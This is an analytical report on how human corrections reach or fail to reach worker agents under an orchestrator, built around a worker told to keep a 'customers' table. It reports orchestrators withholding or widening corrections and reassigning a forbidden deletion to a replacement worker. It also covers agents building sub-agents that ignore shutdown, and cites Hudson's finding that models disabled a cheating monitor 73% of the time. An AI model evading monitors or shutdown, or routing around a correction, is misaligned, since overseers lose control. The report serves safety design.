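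Claude Code's documentation reports that workers sometimes finish a task but fail to mark it complete, which leaves the tasks that depend on it blocked. Anthropic advises users to check whether the work is actually done, then update the status by hand or have the lead nudge the worker. This is good advice when the worker has merely forgotten, but both remedies can cause problems when a human has told the worker not to do T2. A nudge to finish T2 contradicts the human's correction, and marking T2 complete by hand releases T3. A task on the shared list can only be pending, in progress or completed, and none of those describes a task that a person has forbidden. A hold, which is a restriction that only an authorised human can lift, would have to be recorded separately.

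Anthropic notes that the lead also sometimes decides the team has finished while tasks remain, and suggests telling it to keep going. In the customers example, a person who did this without mentioning billing could unknowingly be asking for the deletion.

Status displays can also be wrong. On Cursor's forum, a user called Artemonim reported in *Subagents false complete* that, in a build dated 5 May 2026, opening a running worker made the main chat show it as "Completed". A reply confirmed the bug and recommended the worker's own view as more reliable. The Cursor thread mentioned earlier described the opposite error, a "Stopped" label on running workers. Neither thread shows that the orchestrating model relied on the label, but either label could mislead the person, who might see "Completed" beside A's name and conclude that it is too late to save the table, or see "Stopped" and conclude that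 there is no need to act.

Salesforce's *Agent Script Pattern*, in the copy of 5 November 2026, warns that an agent can "hang or behave unexpectedly" if its general instructions contradict those of one of its subagents. Its example is an event planner with a general rule against suggesting alcohol at children's parties and a subagent that should offer champagne to the adults at a first birthday. The remedy is an explicit override, so that the more specific instructions replace the general ones. Of these warnings, this is the closest to A's situation, since A also has two instructions and can't follow both. However, a developer wrote both of Salesforce's instructions in advance and can edit them before anything runs. Salesforce also doesn't say how often agents hang or what they are doing when they hang.

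### What studies of failed agent teams have measured

The best-known count of failures is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Six experts first studied 150 records of agent teams and drew up a list of failure types. Three annotators then refined the definitions by independently labelling 15 of the records, until their agreement reached 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance agreement. A language model then applied the finished list of 14 types to 1,642 records from seven systems. In a test, it matched the human labels 94% of the time, an agreement score of 0.77 on the same scale. The tasks were mostly programming and mathematics problems.

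Several of the types resemble failures in the customers example:

| Failure type | Share | Nearest counterpart in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating steps already completed | 15.7% | The orchestrator keeps reissuing the order |
| Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% | Livelock |
| Checking the result incorrectly | 9.1% | C tests the wrong table |
| Checking the result partly or not at all | 8.2% | The orchestrator accepts T2 as complete |
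| Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% | The orchestrator doesn't ask why A left T2 undone |
| Ending too early | 6.2% | The orchestrator reports success with T3 undone |
| Withholding information | 0.85% | A doesn't mention the person's message |

Cemri and colleagues call these figures the prevalence of each type, but the 14 figures add up to 100%, so they look like shares of the failures found. It would be wrong to read the first row as "15.7% of runs repeated a step". Most of the runs also used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken.

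More importantly, none of these figures measures what happens after a person directly corrects a worker. Cemri and colleagues deliberately studied teams working autonomously, and they don't describe anyone stepping in to correct a worker. The 0.85% for withheld information therefore doesn't measure how often a worker would fail to pass on a human's correction.

In one of their examples, a small omission led to repeated login failures. An agent in charge of a simulated phone knew what format a username needed but didn't tell its supervisor, and the supervisor didn't ask. If A leaves the person's message out of its report, the orchestrator similarly lacks information that A has.

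Work from 2026 has not filled the gap. Shekkizhar and colleagues used much newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and gave agents private instructions that the others couldn't see, which is a little closer to A's position. But the agents had those instructions from the start, and the study doesn't describe anyone correcting an agent partway through. Shekkizhar and colleagues also relied largely on automated labelling, and they make claims about which failures occur, not how often.

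Other successors reanalyse old records. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses 184 failed runs from an earlier collection and 19 records labelled with a version of Cemri and colleagues' list. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) focuses on failed multi-round discussions, and acknowledges that other settings may reveal the kinds of failure at issue here, which are failures of planning, state tracking and file-level coordination.

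In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) test whether one error makes a later one more likely. They compare how often the later error occurs in runs with and without the earlier one, and check which tends to come first. For some pairs, they also have a language model repair the earlier error, the run continues from there, and another model judges whether the later error has gone. They keep every tool's output as it was in the original run, which isolates the effect on the agent's reasoning but excludes errors that spread through the outside world. The false completion of T2 spreads in both ways. The orchestrator relies on it when it starts B, and the database then rejects B's command because the old table is still there.

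### Why restoring the files is not enough

Suppose a replacement worker, D, has deleted the "customers" table and the person restores it. Restoring the table doesn't update the agents' contexts. D's conversation still records a successful deletion, and the orchestrator's plan still marks T2 as complete. If the orchestrator notices that the table exists, it may conclude that the deletion failed and order it again.

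*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to address this problem. Planarian records versions of an agent's surroundings, called statepoints, which cover its local files, running programs and the changes it has made to remote services. To return to a statepoint, it undoes the remote changes from latest to earliest, then restores the local files and programs. For database changes, it saves the affected rows' old values before the agent's command runs, and it rejects any command it doesn't know how to undo. The paper describes this for changes to rows. Deleting a whole table would need its own undo procedure. Without one, Planarian should refuse the command, which would also keep "customers" from being deleted.

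The Planarian paper distinguishes consistency between local and remote data from "context consistency", which requires the agent to know what has changed around it. After a rollback, the agent's history may describe effects that no longer exist, which can mislead the agent, but erasing the history would remove the evidence of what went wrong. Planarian therefore keeps the history and adds a note that a rollback occurred, with a description of the restored state and the results of earlier attempts from that point.

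For the customers table, the note would have to reach more than one agent. Guo and colleagues describe adding it to the context of an agent that uses Planarian, and they report no test with an orchestrator and several workers. If only D gets the note, the orchestrator will still treat T2 as complete. "The table 'customers' exists again" is accurate, but an agent whose plan requires the deletion could read it as a reason to start over. The note also needs to include the fact that an authorised person wants the table to stay, which Planarian can't infer from the database.

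The evidence for the note itself is limited. With Planarian, an agent playing a Mario game scored 15 times as high as an agent with no snapshots, and in two other games it scored 1.4 times as high. Those agents could return to an earlier point as well as read the notes, so the results don't show how much the notes alone helped. In a test on 50 database tasks, Planarian added 3% to the total time, but the test replayed recorded requests, so it couldn't show whether an agent made better decisions after a rollback. Guo and colleagues argue convincingly that an outdated context misleads agents, but they did not measure that harm separately.

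Planarian also assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent is working on, which is unlikely to be true of a live customer table. If sales staff update a customer's address after the agent has changed the same row, restoring the old values could erase their update.

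## The case for sending every correction through the orchestrator

Most of the failures described so far began when A got information that the orchestrator didn't have. An obvious remedy is to tell the orchestrator first. Under top-only routing, people may send corrections only to the orchestrator, which passes them down to the workers. The person who wants to save "customers" would write "Don't delete 'customers', because billing still reads it" to the orchestrator instead of to A.

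### How the orchestrator can use the correction

Suppose the message reaches the orchestrator while A is still copying. The orchestrator can cancel T2 and tell A to stop after the copy. It can also see that T3 is now impossible, because the old table will keep its name, and redesign T3 before B starts. B could change the company's software to read from "customers_v2" instead of renaming that table. C's tests would then have to check "customers_v2" as well. With both tables in use, a customer's new address might reach only one of them, so the orchestrator could add a task to keep the tables in sync, or ask how long billing will need the old one.

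A could not have made these changes. Its brief covers T1 and T2, and it may not even know that B and C exist.

The new plan also removes the reason for a retry. With T2 cancelled, A is finished once the copy is done, and any replacement for A would get a brief that doesn't mention deletion. The orchestrator doesn't have to mark T2 complete to move on, so B won't start from a false record that T2 was done.

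Top-only routing also removes doubt about who said what, because the orchestrator hears the correction directly from the person instead of relying on a worker's unverified account. Worker A gets one order from its usual source, so it doesn't have to decide whether the person or the orchestrator has more authority.

If the orchestrator removes T2 without accounting for T3, B will still fail at the rename. But no other agent in the system has enough information to revise the whole plan.

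### Systems with one point of contact

Some designs adopt this rule outright. ORCA Framework's *Parent Agent Vs Subagent*, an undated set of rules for agent teams, allows only the parent agent to communicate with the user. The parent also assigns work, reconciles conflicts and enforces approvals. A worker that gets stuck should escalate the problem instead of guessing.

*Multi-agent orchestration modes* (also undated), from the voice and telephone software company AudioCodes, offers the rule as one option among several. In "consult" mode, a main agent handles all communication with the user and passes questions to other agents. In "delegate" mode, the agent that receives a question keeps control and handles the user's follow-ups itself. AudioCodes recommends consulting for simple questions, because the main agent sees the whole conversation and can decide where each message should go. It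 recommends delegating when an agent needs several exchanges with the user. The main agent doesn't know the other agents' instructions, so in consult mode it may send a follow-up to the wrong one. These modes are for conversations with customers, but a correction could also be sent to the wrong agent. "Leave the old one alone" is clear to someone watching A, but the orchestrator might think it refers to something else.

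Codex has a looser arrangement. According to OpenAI's documentation of 26 May 2026, people can open a worker's thread and watch it, but they are expected to give instructions to the main agent, which routes them to the workers.

Codex does let users intervene directly in some ways besides refusing a worker's request for approval. According to a Chinese version of the documentation from 3 September 2026, the code-editor extension has a panel that can stop all running workers. In ChatGPT Work, whose workers run on OpenAI's own systems, the web sidebar only displays workers, with no controls for stopping or steering an individual one.

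Being able to watch the workers matters even if people may speak only to the orchestrator. The person in the customers example stepped in after seeing what A was about to do. Someone who sees only the orchestrator's summaries may not know that a deletion is coming. Sending every correction through the orchestrator doesn't require hiding the workers from people.

### What management research adds

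People argued over this rule long before AI agents existed. Henri Fayol, a French mining engineer and company director, set out the classic version in *General and Industrial Management*, first published in French in 1916. Under his principle of unity of command, "an employee should receive orders from one superior only." A separate principle, unity of direction, requires one head and one plan for all activities with the same objective. According to HRM Guide's *Human Resource Management*, Fayol thought dual command made subordinates uncertain and hesitant and brought their managers into conflict.

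A direct correction breaks unity of command as soon as A reads it. It then threatens unity of direction, because A is following one plan while B and C follow another. The second problem is more serious in the customers example, because even if A were sure that the person outranks the orchestrator and obeyed, B's brief would still depend on the deletion.

Fayol drew his principles from his experience as a manager rather than from tests. Sutherland and Canwell (2004) note in *Key Concepts in Management* that many later theorists disagreed with him. He also worried about what dual command would do to authority and discipline among staff, a concern with no obvious equivalent in a team of language models.

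Rizzo, House and Lirtzman (1970) later developed questionnaires to measure role conflict, where the demands on an employee are incompatible, and role ambiguity, where it is unclear what the job requires. Managers' answers showed that the two were distinct and independent. In two samples, the scores tended to correlate in the expected directions with management practices and leaders' behaviour, and with employees' satisfaction, anxiety and inclination to leave.

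Other researchers retested the questionnaires on 540 people in five samples. *An Analysis of Role Conflict and Ambiguity Scales* reports that a wish to give socially acceptable answers affected the responses about ambiguity but not those about conflict. That is mildly reassuring about the conflict scale, although the scale still records what employees say about their own jobs.

These results only weakly support sending every correction through the orchestrator. The correlations don't show that having two bosses causes anxiety, and role conflict covers more than having two bosses. The questionnaires also didn't measure whether employees with conflicting orders did the wrong task or damaged anything. Most importantly, evidence about employees applies to AI workers only by analogy. Worker agents don't resign, and we would need to test them to find out whether they handle two sets of orders badly.

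Sending every correction through the orchestrator can remove conflicting orders but still leave a worker's instructions ambiguous. If the orchestrator tells worker A to "skip the deletion" without giving a reason, A has no conflicting orders, but it doesn't know whether it may rename or empty the table, either of which would break billing.

### How long a correction takes to arrive

Under top-only routing, the orchestrator has to read the correction, and then A has to read the orchestrator's message. Either step can be slow. If the orchestrator is in a long tool call that waits for its workers, it might not see the correction until A has finished.

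The orchestrator also needs a way to reach a worker that is already running. The 22 November 2026 version of OpenAI's multi-agent interface for developers has several. One tool queues a message for a worker, and another interrupts the worker's current turn without deleting its context. If the orchestrator queued "don't delete 'customers'", the worker could delete the table before reading the message, even though the orchestrator had understood the correction.

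In some systems the orchestrator can't change a worker's instructions at all until the worker finishes. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, calculate how often an intervention would then come in time. They make three assumptions:

- A worker runs for *H* steps, and the orchestrator can intervene only at the end.
- A mismatch between the worker's setup and what the task needs is equally likely to arise at any point in the run.
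- An intervention is timely only if it comes within *δ* steps of the mismatch.

If the mismatch arises at step *τ*, the orchestrator intervenes *H* − *τ* steps later. This delay is equally likely to take any value between 0 and *H*, so it averages *H*/2. The chance that the orchestrator intervenes in time is *δ*/*H*, or 1 if the window *δ* is longer than the run. Shorter runs improve the odds, but a worker needs at least *H*<sub>min</sub> steps to do coherent work, so the chance can't exceed *δ*/*H*<sub>min</sub>.

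Take a run of 40 steps and a window of 4. The average delay is 20 steps, and the chance of a timely intervention is 4/40, or 10%. If workers need at least 20 steps for coherent work, cutting the run to that minimum raises the chance to 20%, and no schedule that waits for the end of a run can do better. The same arithmetic shows what happens if the orchestrator can step in at regular intervals during the 40 steps:

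| When the orchestrator can intervene | Average delay | Chance of intervening within 4 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Only after step 40 | 20 steps | 10% |
| Every 20 steps | 10 steps | 20% |
| Every 10 steps | 5 steps | 40% |
| Every 5 steps | 2.5 steps | 80% |

The paper is about orchestrators that adjust a worker's task, context, tools or budget. Applying it to human corrections is an inference, and the second assumption fits people poorly, because a person is probably more likely to object just after reading a plan, or when a worker is about to do something drastic, than at a random moment.

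The formula is also too optimistic for the customers table. If A does T1 and T2 in one run, a correction held until the run ends will always arrive too late to prevent the deletion. The orchestrator could avoid this by assigning A only the copy, then checking for new messages before assigning the deletion. That adds one exchange to the job, which seems worthwhile when the next step is irreversible.

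So the calculation counts against orchestrators that can't reach a running worker, but top-only routing doesn't require such an orchestrator. POrchestra, the system Feng and colleagues propose, sends every adjustment through the orchestrator. A worker can pause at any point and send the orchestrator its status, a request and supporting evidence. The orchestrator then either stops the worker or revises its task or resources and lets it continue with its history intact.

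One example shows how consulting the orchestrator mid-task helps when circumstances change. A user wanted a worker to email a client about a reservation and, if the client confirmed within three minutes, book a cab and send a group message. As emails from other people came in, the worker asked the orchestrator three times what to do, then found the right confirmation and completed the job. In AOrchestra, a rival system, the orchestrator acts only after a worker has finished. It used two workers on the same task, and both concluded that no confirmation had come.

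That is a single pair of runs, but the benchmark results support the same conclusion. On GAIA2, a set of tasks in which conditions change while agents work, POrchestra succeeded on 55.5% and AOrchestra on 43.0% when both used DeepSeek-V4-Flash for their workers. On the tasks that test adaptability, the figures were 46.9% and 24.1%. The two systems differ in more than the timing of interventions, so timing may not explain the whole gap. In a more controlled test, in which workers lost tools at random moments, POrchestra recovered in 92% of cases, with an average delay of 1.67 steps. Having the orchestrator intervene every few steps also improved recovery, but it cost more and could disrupt the workers enough to lower overall success.

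However, POrchestra's speed depends on the worker noticing that something is wrong. A can tell when a tool has disappeared, but nothing in its task shows that billing reads "customers". The published algorithm runs a worker until it pauses or finishes, and the orchestrator makes its next decision only then. A person's message to the orchestrator would probably have to wait too, and A would see no reason to pause before the deletion. Top-only routing needs an orchestrator that a person can interrupt and that can interrupt its workers.

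### Whether the correction arrives intact

An orchestrator rarely passes on a message word for word. Nikolay_Kolev, a user of the code editor Cursor, complained about this in a forum post, *Orchestrator agent pollutes and overrides prompt context passed to sub-agents*. Using a build from 20 May 2026, he had asked for a particular worker and typed "that looks great, now let's open PRs for all of these changes." (PRs, or pull requests, propose changes to shared code.) The main agent turned this into a long brief with a summary of the code, a guess at the branch name, a list of tasks and a reminder never to change certain settings. Kolev reported that such additions were often out of date or wrong, and that they led workers to fail or ignore their original instructions.

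The orchestrator also wrote in the brief that the user had authorised "commits and pushes", which he hadn't mentioned. This was a fair inference, since opening a pull request normally requires both, but it shows how an orchestrator can turn a request into a broader permission. In the customers example, it might turn "don't delete 'customers', because billing still reads it" into "keep 'customers' until billing has moved". A could then check billing, decide that it had moved, and delete the table without asking anyone.

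A reply on Cursor's behalf explained that the main agent was following Cursor's instructions to write a highly detailed brief, because the worker can't see the user's message or the earlier conversation. The reply also said the model might be at fault, since early reports suggested that it sometimes ignored direct requests. This is one user's complaint about one model, so it doesn't show how often rewriting does harm.

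Feng and colleagues describe two similar errors in their own system. In one run, a worker had to find the postal code with the lowest property crime rate. The orchestrator already had the rates for 18 postal codes, including the true minimum, but left them out of the brief. The worker noticed the gap and asked. In the other run, a worker asked for help finding a website, and the orchestrator gave it a guessed address. That address belonged to an essay-writing service, and the task eventually timed out. A confident addition that the worker can't check is much more dangerous than an omission it can detect.

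Supporters of sending every correction through the orchestrator can reasonably reply that it can forward a correction verbatim. *Give a parent agent possibility to forward request as is*, a feature request by marcus_johansson, proposes this for agents in Drupal, a system for managing websites. The parent agent would output a single special token, and the software would replace it with the user's original instructions before the worker saw them. This would preserve the wording, and it would be faster and cheaper than having a model write the message out again. The request includes no test results.

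Forwarding the exact words works well for "don't delete 'customers', because billing still reads it", which makes sense on its own. It would have worked less well for Kolev's message, because a worker that hadn't seen the conversation wouldn't know what "all of these changes" meant. A better message would contain the person's exact words, marked by the software as coming from the user, and keep the orchestrator's explanation separate. A could then tell the instruction from the orchestrator's interpretation.

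The person may also want to check what the orchestrator passed on, which can be hard. In OpenAI's multi-agent interface, the developer's application receives messages between agents in encrypted form. In OpenAI's separate interface for longer agent sessions, the live event stream can omit the content of messages to workers, although developers can inspect each worker's saved history afterwards, according to OpenAI's documentation of 27 October 2026. A developer who sends every correction through the orchestrator has good reason to show people the exact text that each worker received.

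### When the orchestrator is at fault

Under verbatim forwarding, the orchestrator still decides whether to forward anything. A defiant orchestrator could acknowledge the correction and never send it. A careless one could put it off until A reports, then lose it when a summary replaces the conversation. One that has crashed or is stuck in a loop may not read it. A's corrigibility doesn't help in any of these cases, because the correction never reaches it.

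The person might not find out for some time, because the orchestrator also writes the final report. ORCA Framework gives the parent agent even more responsibility by putting it in charge of approvals and guardrails. If the parent fails, those protections may fail too.

Allowing direct corrections wouldn't fully solve this problem, because a defiant orchestrator could still have another worker delete the table. Someone would have to shut down the whole job or take away the agents' permission to delete tables. Top-only routing allows both, provided the shutdown is a command to the software and not a request the orchestrator can refuse.

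A shutdown at the top protects "customers" only if it also reaches A. In OpenClaw, the open-source agent system mentioned earlier, that depends on the command. The copy of OpenClaw's documentation from 10 September 2026 describes these:

| Command | What it stops | Does it reach the workers? |
|---|---|---|
| `/stop`, typed in the orchestrator's chat | The session's current work and everything in its queues | Yes, including workers that other workers started |
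| `sessions.abort` for the whole session | The session's current work, but queued follow-ups stay unless the caller also asks to clear them | Yes |
| `chat.abort` or `sessions.abort` with the identifier of one run | That run only | Yes, with an exception for some recovered runs |
| `chat.abort` with no identifier | The orchestrator's chat activity | No |

The last command is the dangerous one for the customers table because it would stop the orchestrator, which could then no longer keep A from continuing the deletion. The exception in the third row applies when `sessions.abort` targets certain runs that OpenClaw has recovered. If the parent run does not accept the stop, is no longer active or is already finishing, its workers continue.

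Waiting for the orchestrator to finish doesn't help either. Once OpenClaw has accepted a worker, it runs independently and continues after its parent completes normally or times out. By default, workers can also start their own workers, up to five levels deep, so a stop may have to pass through several levels to reach them all.

OpenClaw reports an incomplete cancellation as an error, and `/stop` reports how many workers it stopped and how many it failed to stop. Someone trying to save a table should read those numbers, then look at any remaining background tasks and cancel them again. OpenClaw warns that an acknowledged request doesn't mean everything has shut down at once.

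Even when a stop reaches every worker, it doesn't include the reason. According to OpenAI's documentation of 3 September 2026, Codex by default records an interruption in a message that the model can see. The person still has to supply the reason, and should give it to the orchestrator and check that the new plan no longer includes T2 before anyone restarts the job.

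## The case for correcting any worker directly

The person in the customers example saw the deletion coming because they had A's conversation open. People often notice a mistake only there. Suppose the plan had been fine, but A had connected to the live database instead of a test copy. Someone watching A's commands could spot the error and tell A to switch, but they couldn't find it by reading the plan, which doesn't mention connections. This kind of correction leaves the plan accurate, so the orchestrator has no reason to undo it.

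A correction sent through the orchestrator may also arrive too late to stop the deletion. Hudson (2026) notes in *Corrigibility Transformation* that even an agent that accepts every update can do significant damage before anyone requests one.

Top-only routing also relies on the orchestrator to act on a correction to its own plan. If the plan is wrong because the orchestrator misunderstood the job, the same misunderstanding may lead it to misread the correction or give it too little weight.

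### A stop that doesn't depend on the faulty agent

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines this last problem in a small game. An AI system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the human knows which, and the system has to learn from the human's instructions. In 10% of games, a programming error flips a sign in the system's reward function, so the system values an outcome worth −50 at +54. The faulty system then takes the risky action whatever the human says. This causes a loss of 50 in 5% of games, or 2.5 per game on average, while the best possible outcome of any game is worth 2.

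Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help if the system weighs it like any other instruction, because the faulty system ignores it. Carey then hard-codes the system to obey, so the human can order the safe action followed by a shutdown. A sound system earns 1 and a faulty one shuts down with 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty system can avoid the point where the shutdown works, it does, and the average is negative again.

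Carey concludes that obedience to a stop should rest on weak assumptions, such as one small, verified module working correctly, rather than on the system having the right goals. A command that halts A's process comes close to this because it works even if the orchestrator's plan is badly wrong. A correction sent to the orchestrator works only if the orchestrator handles it properly. The game has only one AI system, so this is an analogy, but it also extends to the way around the shutdown, since an orchestrator that can't get A to delete "customers" can give the deletion to another agent.

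### Why an orchestrator might create workers that can't be stopped

Direct correction also depends on workers accepting it, and the orchestrator creates the workers. The definition of corrigibility in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) requires an agent to preserve its programmers' ability to correct or shut down the system as it creates new subsystems, and to create new agents only if they are corrigible too.

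They found this hard to achieve for an agent that maximises a utility function, a numerical score of how good an outcome is. They studied an agent with a normal goal, *U*<sub>N</sub>, and a shutdown goal, *U*<sub>S</sub>, which rewards stopping. If nobody presses the shutdown button, the agent receives *U*<sub>N</sub>. If somebody does, it receives *U*<sub>S</sub> plus an adjustment:

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | not pressed; *a*] − E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | pressed; *a*]

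Here *a* is the action the agent takes before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button, and E is an expected value. The adjustment makes the two outcomes equally attractive, so the agent has no incentive to make a press more or less likely, but it also has no incentive to make sure that anything it creates can be stopped.

In their example, the agent starts a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that making the machinery obey the shutdown button lowers the score by 1, and that letting it keep running after a shutdown would lower the score by 1,000.

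| Machinery | Expected *U*<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses | *U*<sub>S</sub> if someone presses | Adjustment | Total if someone presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Ignores the button | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The agent prefers the machinery that ignores the button because the adjustment fully cancels the penalty. Soares and colleagues prove this for their three-step model, no matter how small the saving or how large the penalty, but they leave the problem open.

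In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) proposes a repair and tests it in a simulated car factory. The main agent earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. Once people press a button to end petrol production, it loses 2 for each new petrol car. The agent can also build a second petrol line, run by a sub-agent, in two versions that cost the same. One version stops when the main agent sends it a signal, and the other keeps building petrol cars whatever happens.

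With only an adjustment for the button press, the main agent has no reason to build one version over another. Holtman therefore adds a penalty of 10,000 for any situation where an agent with the post-button goal could no longer reach a minimum score. The main agent then builds the stoppable line.

In Holtman's example, people can stop the sub-agent only through the main agent. The main agent's signal takes effect one step late, so the line produces ten more petrol cars after someone presses the button. The example therefore supports making workers stoppable, but it doesn't show that people need to reach them directly. If anything, the delay illustrates a drawback of going through the main agent.

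The penalty also doesn't cover some sub-agents. A sub-agent that builds only petrol engines never lowers the post-button score, which counts finished cars, so the main agent has no reason to make it stoppable. In the customers example, a rule that counted only deleted tables would also miss a worker that wrote the deletion script for another worker to run.

Holtman's proof that the main agent is corrigible needs three assumptions. The agent must always have, and choose, a best action that leaves its reward function intact. Neither its rewards nor the behaviour of the outside world may depend on which reward function is stored inside it. For sub-agents in general, Holtman also assumes that advanced agents may change their plans and will therefore want sub-agents they can stop and reassign. This is plausible, but it only gives an orchestrator a reason to make workers obey the orchestrator,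 and no reason to make them obey a person who contradicts it.

### Making corrigibility hereditary

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes inheritance part of the design. A human and an assistant play a game with a fixed number of rounds. In each round the assistant can shut down, propose an action and wait for approval, or simply act. One of the possible actions, called "spawn", starts a new agent. The assistant is corrigible if it meets four conditions in every round before shutdown:

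- **C1, shutdown on request:** if either party chooses "off", the game enters a shutdown state and stays there.
- **C2, no interference with the switch:** the assistant never disables, hides or presses the off switch, and its move doesn't increase the expected loss of human control compared with doing nothing.
- **C3, corrigible progeny:** every agent it spawns meets C1 to C3 in all later rounds.
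- **C4, goal pursuit:** within those limits, it does its task as well as it can.

To meet them, Nayebi gives the assistant five separate goals, in descending order of weight: deference to the human, keeping the switch usable, truthfulness, avoiding irreversible changes, and the task. C3 holds because the spawn action copies these goals into the new agent. Nayebi then proves an upper limit on the chance that the assistant ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step. The limit depends on the errors in the assistant's learned goals and its planning.

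The assumptions are much more restrictive than they look, because they require the assistant to value the next round less than a ninth as much as this one. The discount factor, *γ*, is the value of the next round relative to this one. One safety margin can't be larger than the fourth weight, *α*<sub>4</sub>, but it must exceed 2*γ*/(1 − *γ*) times a sum that includes the four largest weights. That sum is more than 4*α*<sub>4</sub>, so 8*γ*/(1 − *γ*) must be less than 1, and *γ* must be below 1/9.

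The limit also weakens quickly as the game gets longer. For *T* rounds, it contains the factor (*γ*<sup>−*T*</sup> − 1)/(*γ*<sup>−1</sup> − 1). With *γ* = 0.1 and ten rounds, this is about 1.1 billion, so the limit is useless unless the errors are tiny. A database migration could easily take more than ten steps. C1 to C4 are still a useful definition, but the proof is little assurance about a long job.

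Copying values into each new agent is at least easier than checking arbitrary agents afterwards. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever violate the conditions, because such a procedure could also decide whether any computer program eventually halts, which is impossible. Checking whether an agent violates them within a limited number of steps is feasible.

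Hudson uses a penalty instead. A goal is "recursively corrigible" if it is corrigible and any agents it gives a reason to create have recursively corrigible goals too. The construction works as follows:

1. The agent gets a free way to refuse updates to itself and to any agents it creates, so it has no reason to spend effort on blocking them.
2. Each action earns what it would have been worth if the agent had refused updates, whether or not it did. A small bonus for accepting makes acceptance the better choice.
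3. Any action that creates an agent without a recursively corrigible goal incurs a penalty larger than the whole range of possible action values, so it is never worth taking.

Hudson assumes that the original goal places no value on its own survival. To prove that performance doesn't suffer before an update, Hudson also assumes that an action has the same effects whatever goal the agent holds. The biggest assumption is that there is a known list of the actions that create agents without recursively corrigible goals. Hudson suggests approximating this list in the short term with actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

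Some evidence supports the basic method. Hudson gave three language models coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, and warned them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the models knew how to disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1%. Each model worked alone, so the test doesn't show whether an orchestrator would create corrigible workers.

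Orchestrators in current products are language models and don't maximise a known utility function, so none of these proofs applies to them directly. They also don't design their workers' goals, because the vendor trains the models and the orchestrator mostly supplies a brief. The closest practical equivalent of Holtman's unstoppable line is probably a worker whose brief includes "take instructions only from me". A developer could guard against this by giving every worker a standing rule about human corrections that takes priority over the brief, much as Nayebi's spawn action copies the same values into every new agent.

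### Every agent is corrigible and the table is gone

Even if all of this works, the company can still lose "customers" if an orchestrator that hasn't received the correction replaces A with D and reuses the original brief.

| Condition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A stops when an authorised person tells it to | Yes | A kept the table |
| People can still stop the agents | Yes | Anyone watching D could have stopped it too |
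| The orchestrator creates only corrigible workers | Yes | D would have obeyed the same message |
| The system respects the correction | No | Nobody gave D the message |

D wouldn't be on Hudson's list of forbidden creations, because nothing is wrong with its goals. D also satisfies C3. The formal conditions restrict what kind of agent the orchestrator may create, but the damage here comes from the task the orchestrator gave to an acceptable agent.

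Worker-level corrigibility means that every agent that has received the correction respects it. System-level corrigibility means that if any agent has received the correction, every agent respects it until an authorised person withdraws it. D trivially meets the first condition because it never received the correction. Meeting the second requires some way for the correction, or at least its effect, to get from A to D.

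The formal papers mostly avoid this gap because their shutdown signals apply to the whole system. In Soares and colleagues' example, the machinery is supposed to halt when someone presses a single button, and choosing "off" ends Nayebi's entire game. A direct correction stops one task by one worker and leaves the other agents running. A designer could use C2 to close part of the gap by counting the replacement of a stopped worker as a loss of human control. But an orchestrator that didn't know why A had left the table alone wouldn't know that the rule applied.

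*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) comes closer to a system-level definition. In its game, each of two agents can act on its own or let the human choose for it. The paper calls the game corrigible only if it has a single equilibrium, in which both agents let the human choose. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies where neither agent would gain by changing only its own. An obedient A paired with an orchestrator that acts on its own would fail this test. If the orchestrator had asked the person before reassigning T2, the person could have refused.

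They assume that the human follows a fixed strategy and that each agent acts optimally on its beliefs. Even then, the pair can behave strangely. In one of their examples, an agent becomes more willing to accept supervision in some cases as the human becomes less rational. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that two agents will defer to people when working together just because each does when tested separately.

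### What a person watching one worker can't see

One objection to direct correction is that someone watching A may not know what B and C need. Suppose the person tells A, "Forget the copy. Just add the new columns to 'customers'." That looks sensible to someone who sees only A's conversation, but B then has no "customers_v2" to rename, and the company's software may not work with the altered table. If the person had just told A to stop before the deletion, B's rename would have failed with an error, and both tables would still exist.

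*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) explains that this kind of intervention is difficult because the person needs to know which of the orchestrator's earlier decisions caused the problem and which later decisions a change would invalidate. An intervention at the wrong point may be wasted because the system reverts, or destructive because other workers continue on stale assumptions. In the customers example, the orchestrator's choice to include T2 caused the problem, but the person corrected A, which was only carrying out that choice.

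This is a strong reason not to let people redirect a worker without seeing the rest of the job. It is usually a weaker reason not to let them stop one, but some tasks are dangerous to leave half done. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if it receives a shutdown signal while constructing a building. Letting go of the heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, and taking the building apart could keep parts of the agent running for days. A could face a milder version of this problem if it had paused billing during the copy, because an immediate stop would leave billing paused. The developer should decide in advance what A must finish or reverse when someone stops it, because that person can't be expected to know.

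In Nayebi's restatement, Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) proves that human oversight is beneficial on average under three conditions. The agent must shut down when told to. The human must stop it whenever stopping has a better expected result than continuing, given what the human knows. And shutting down at the start must not be harmful on average.

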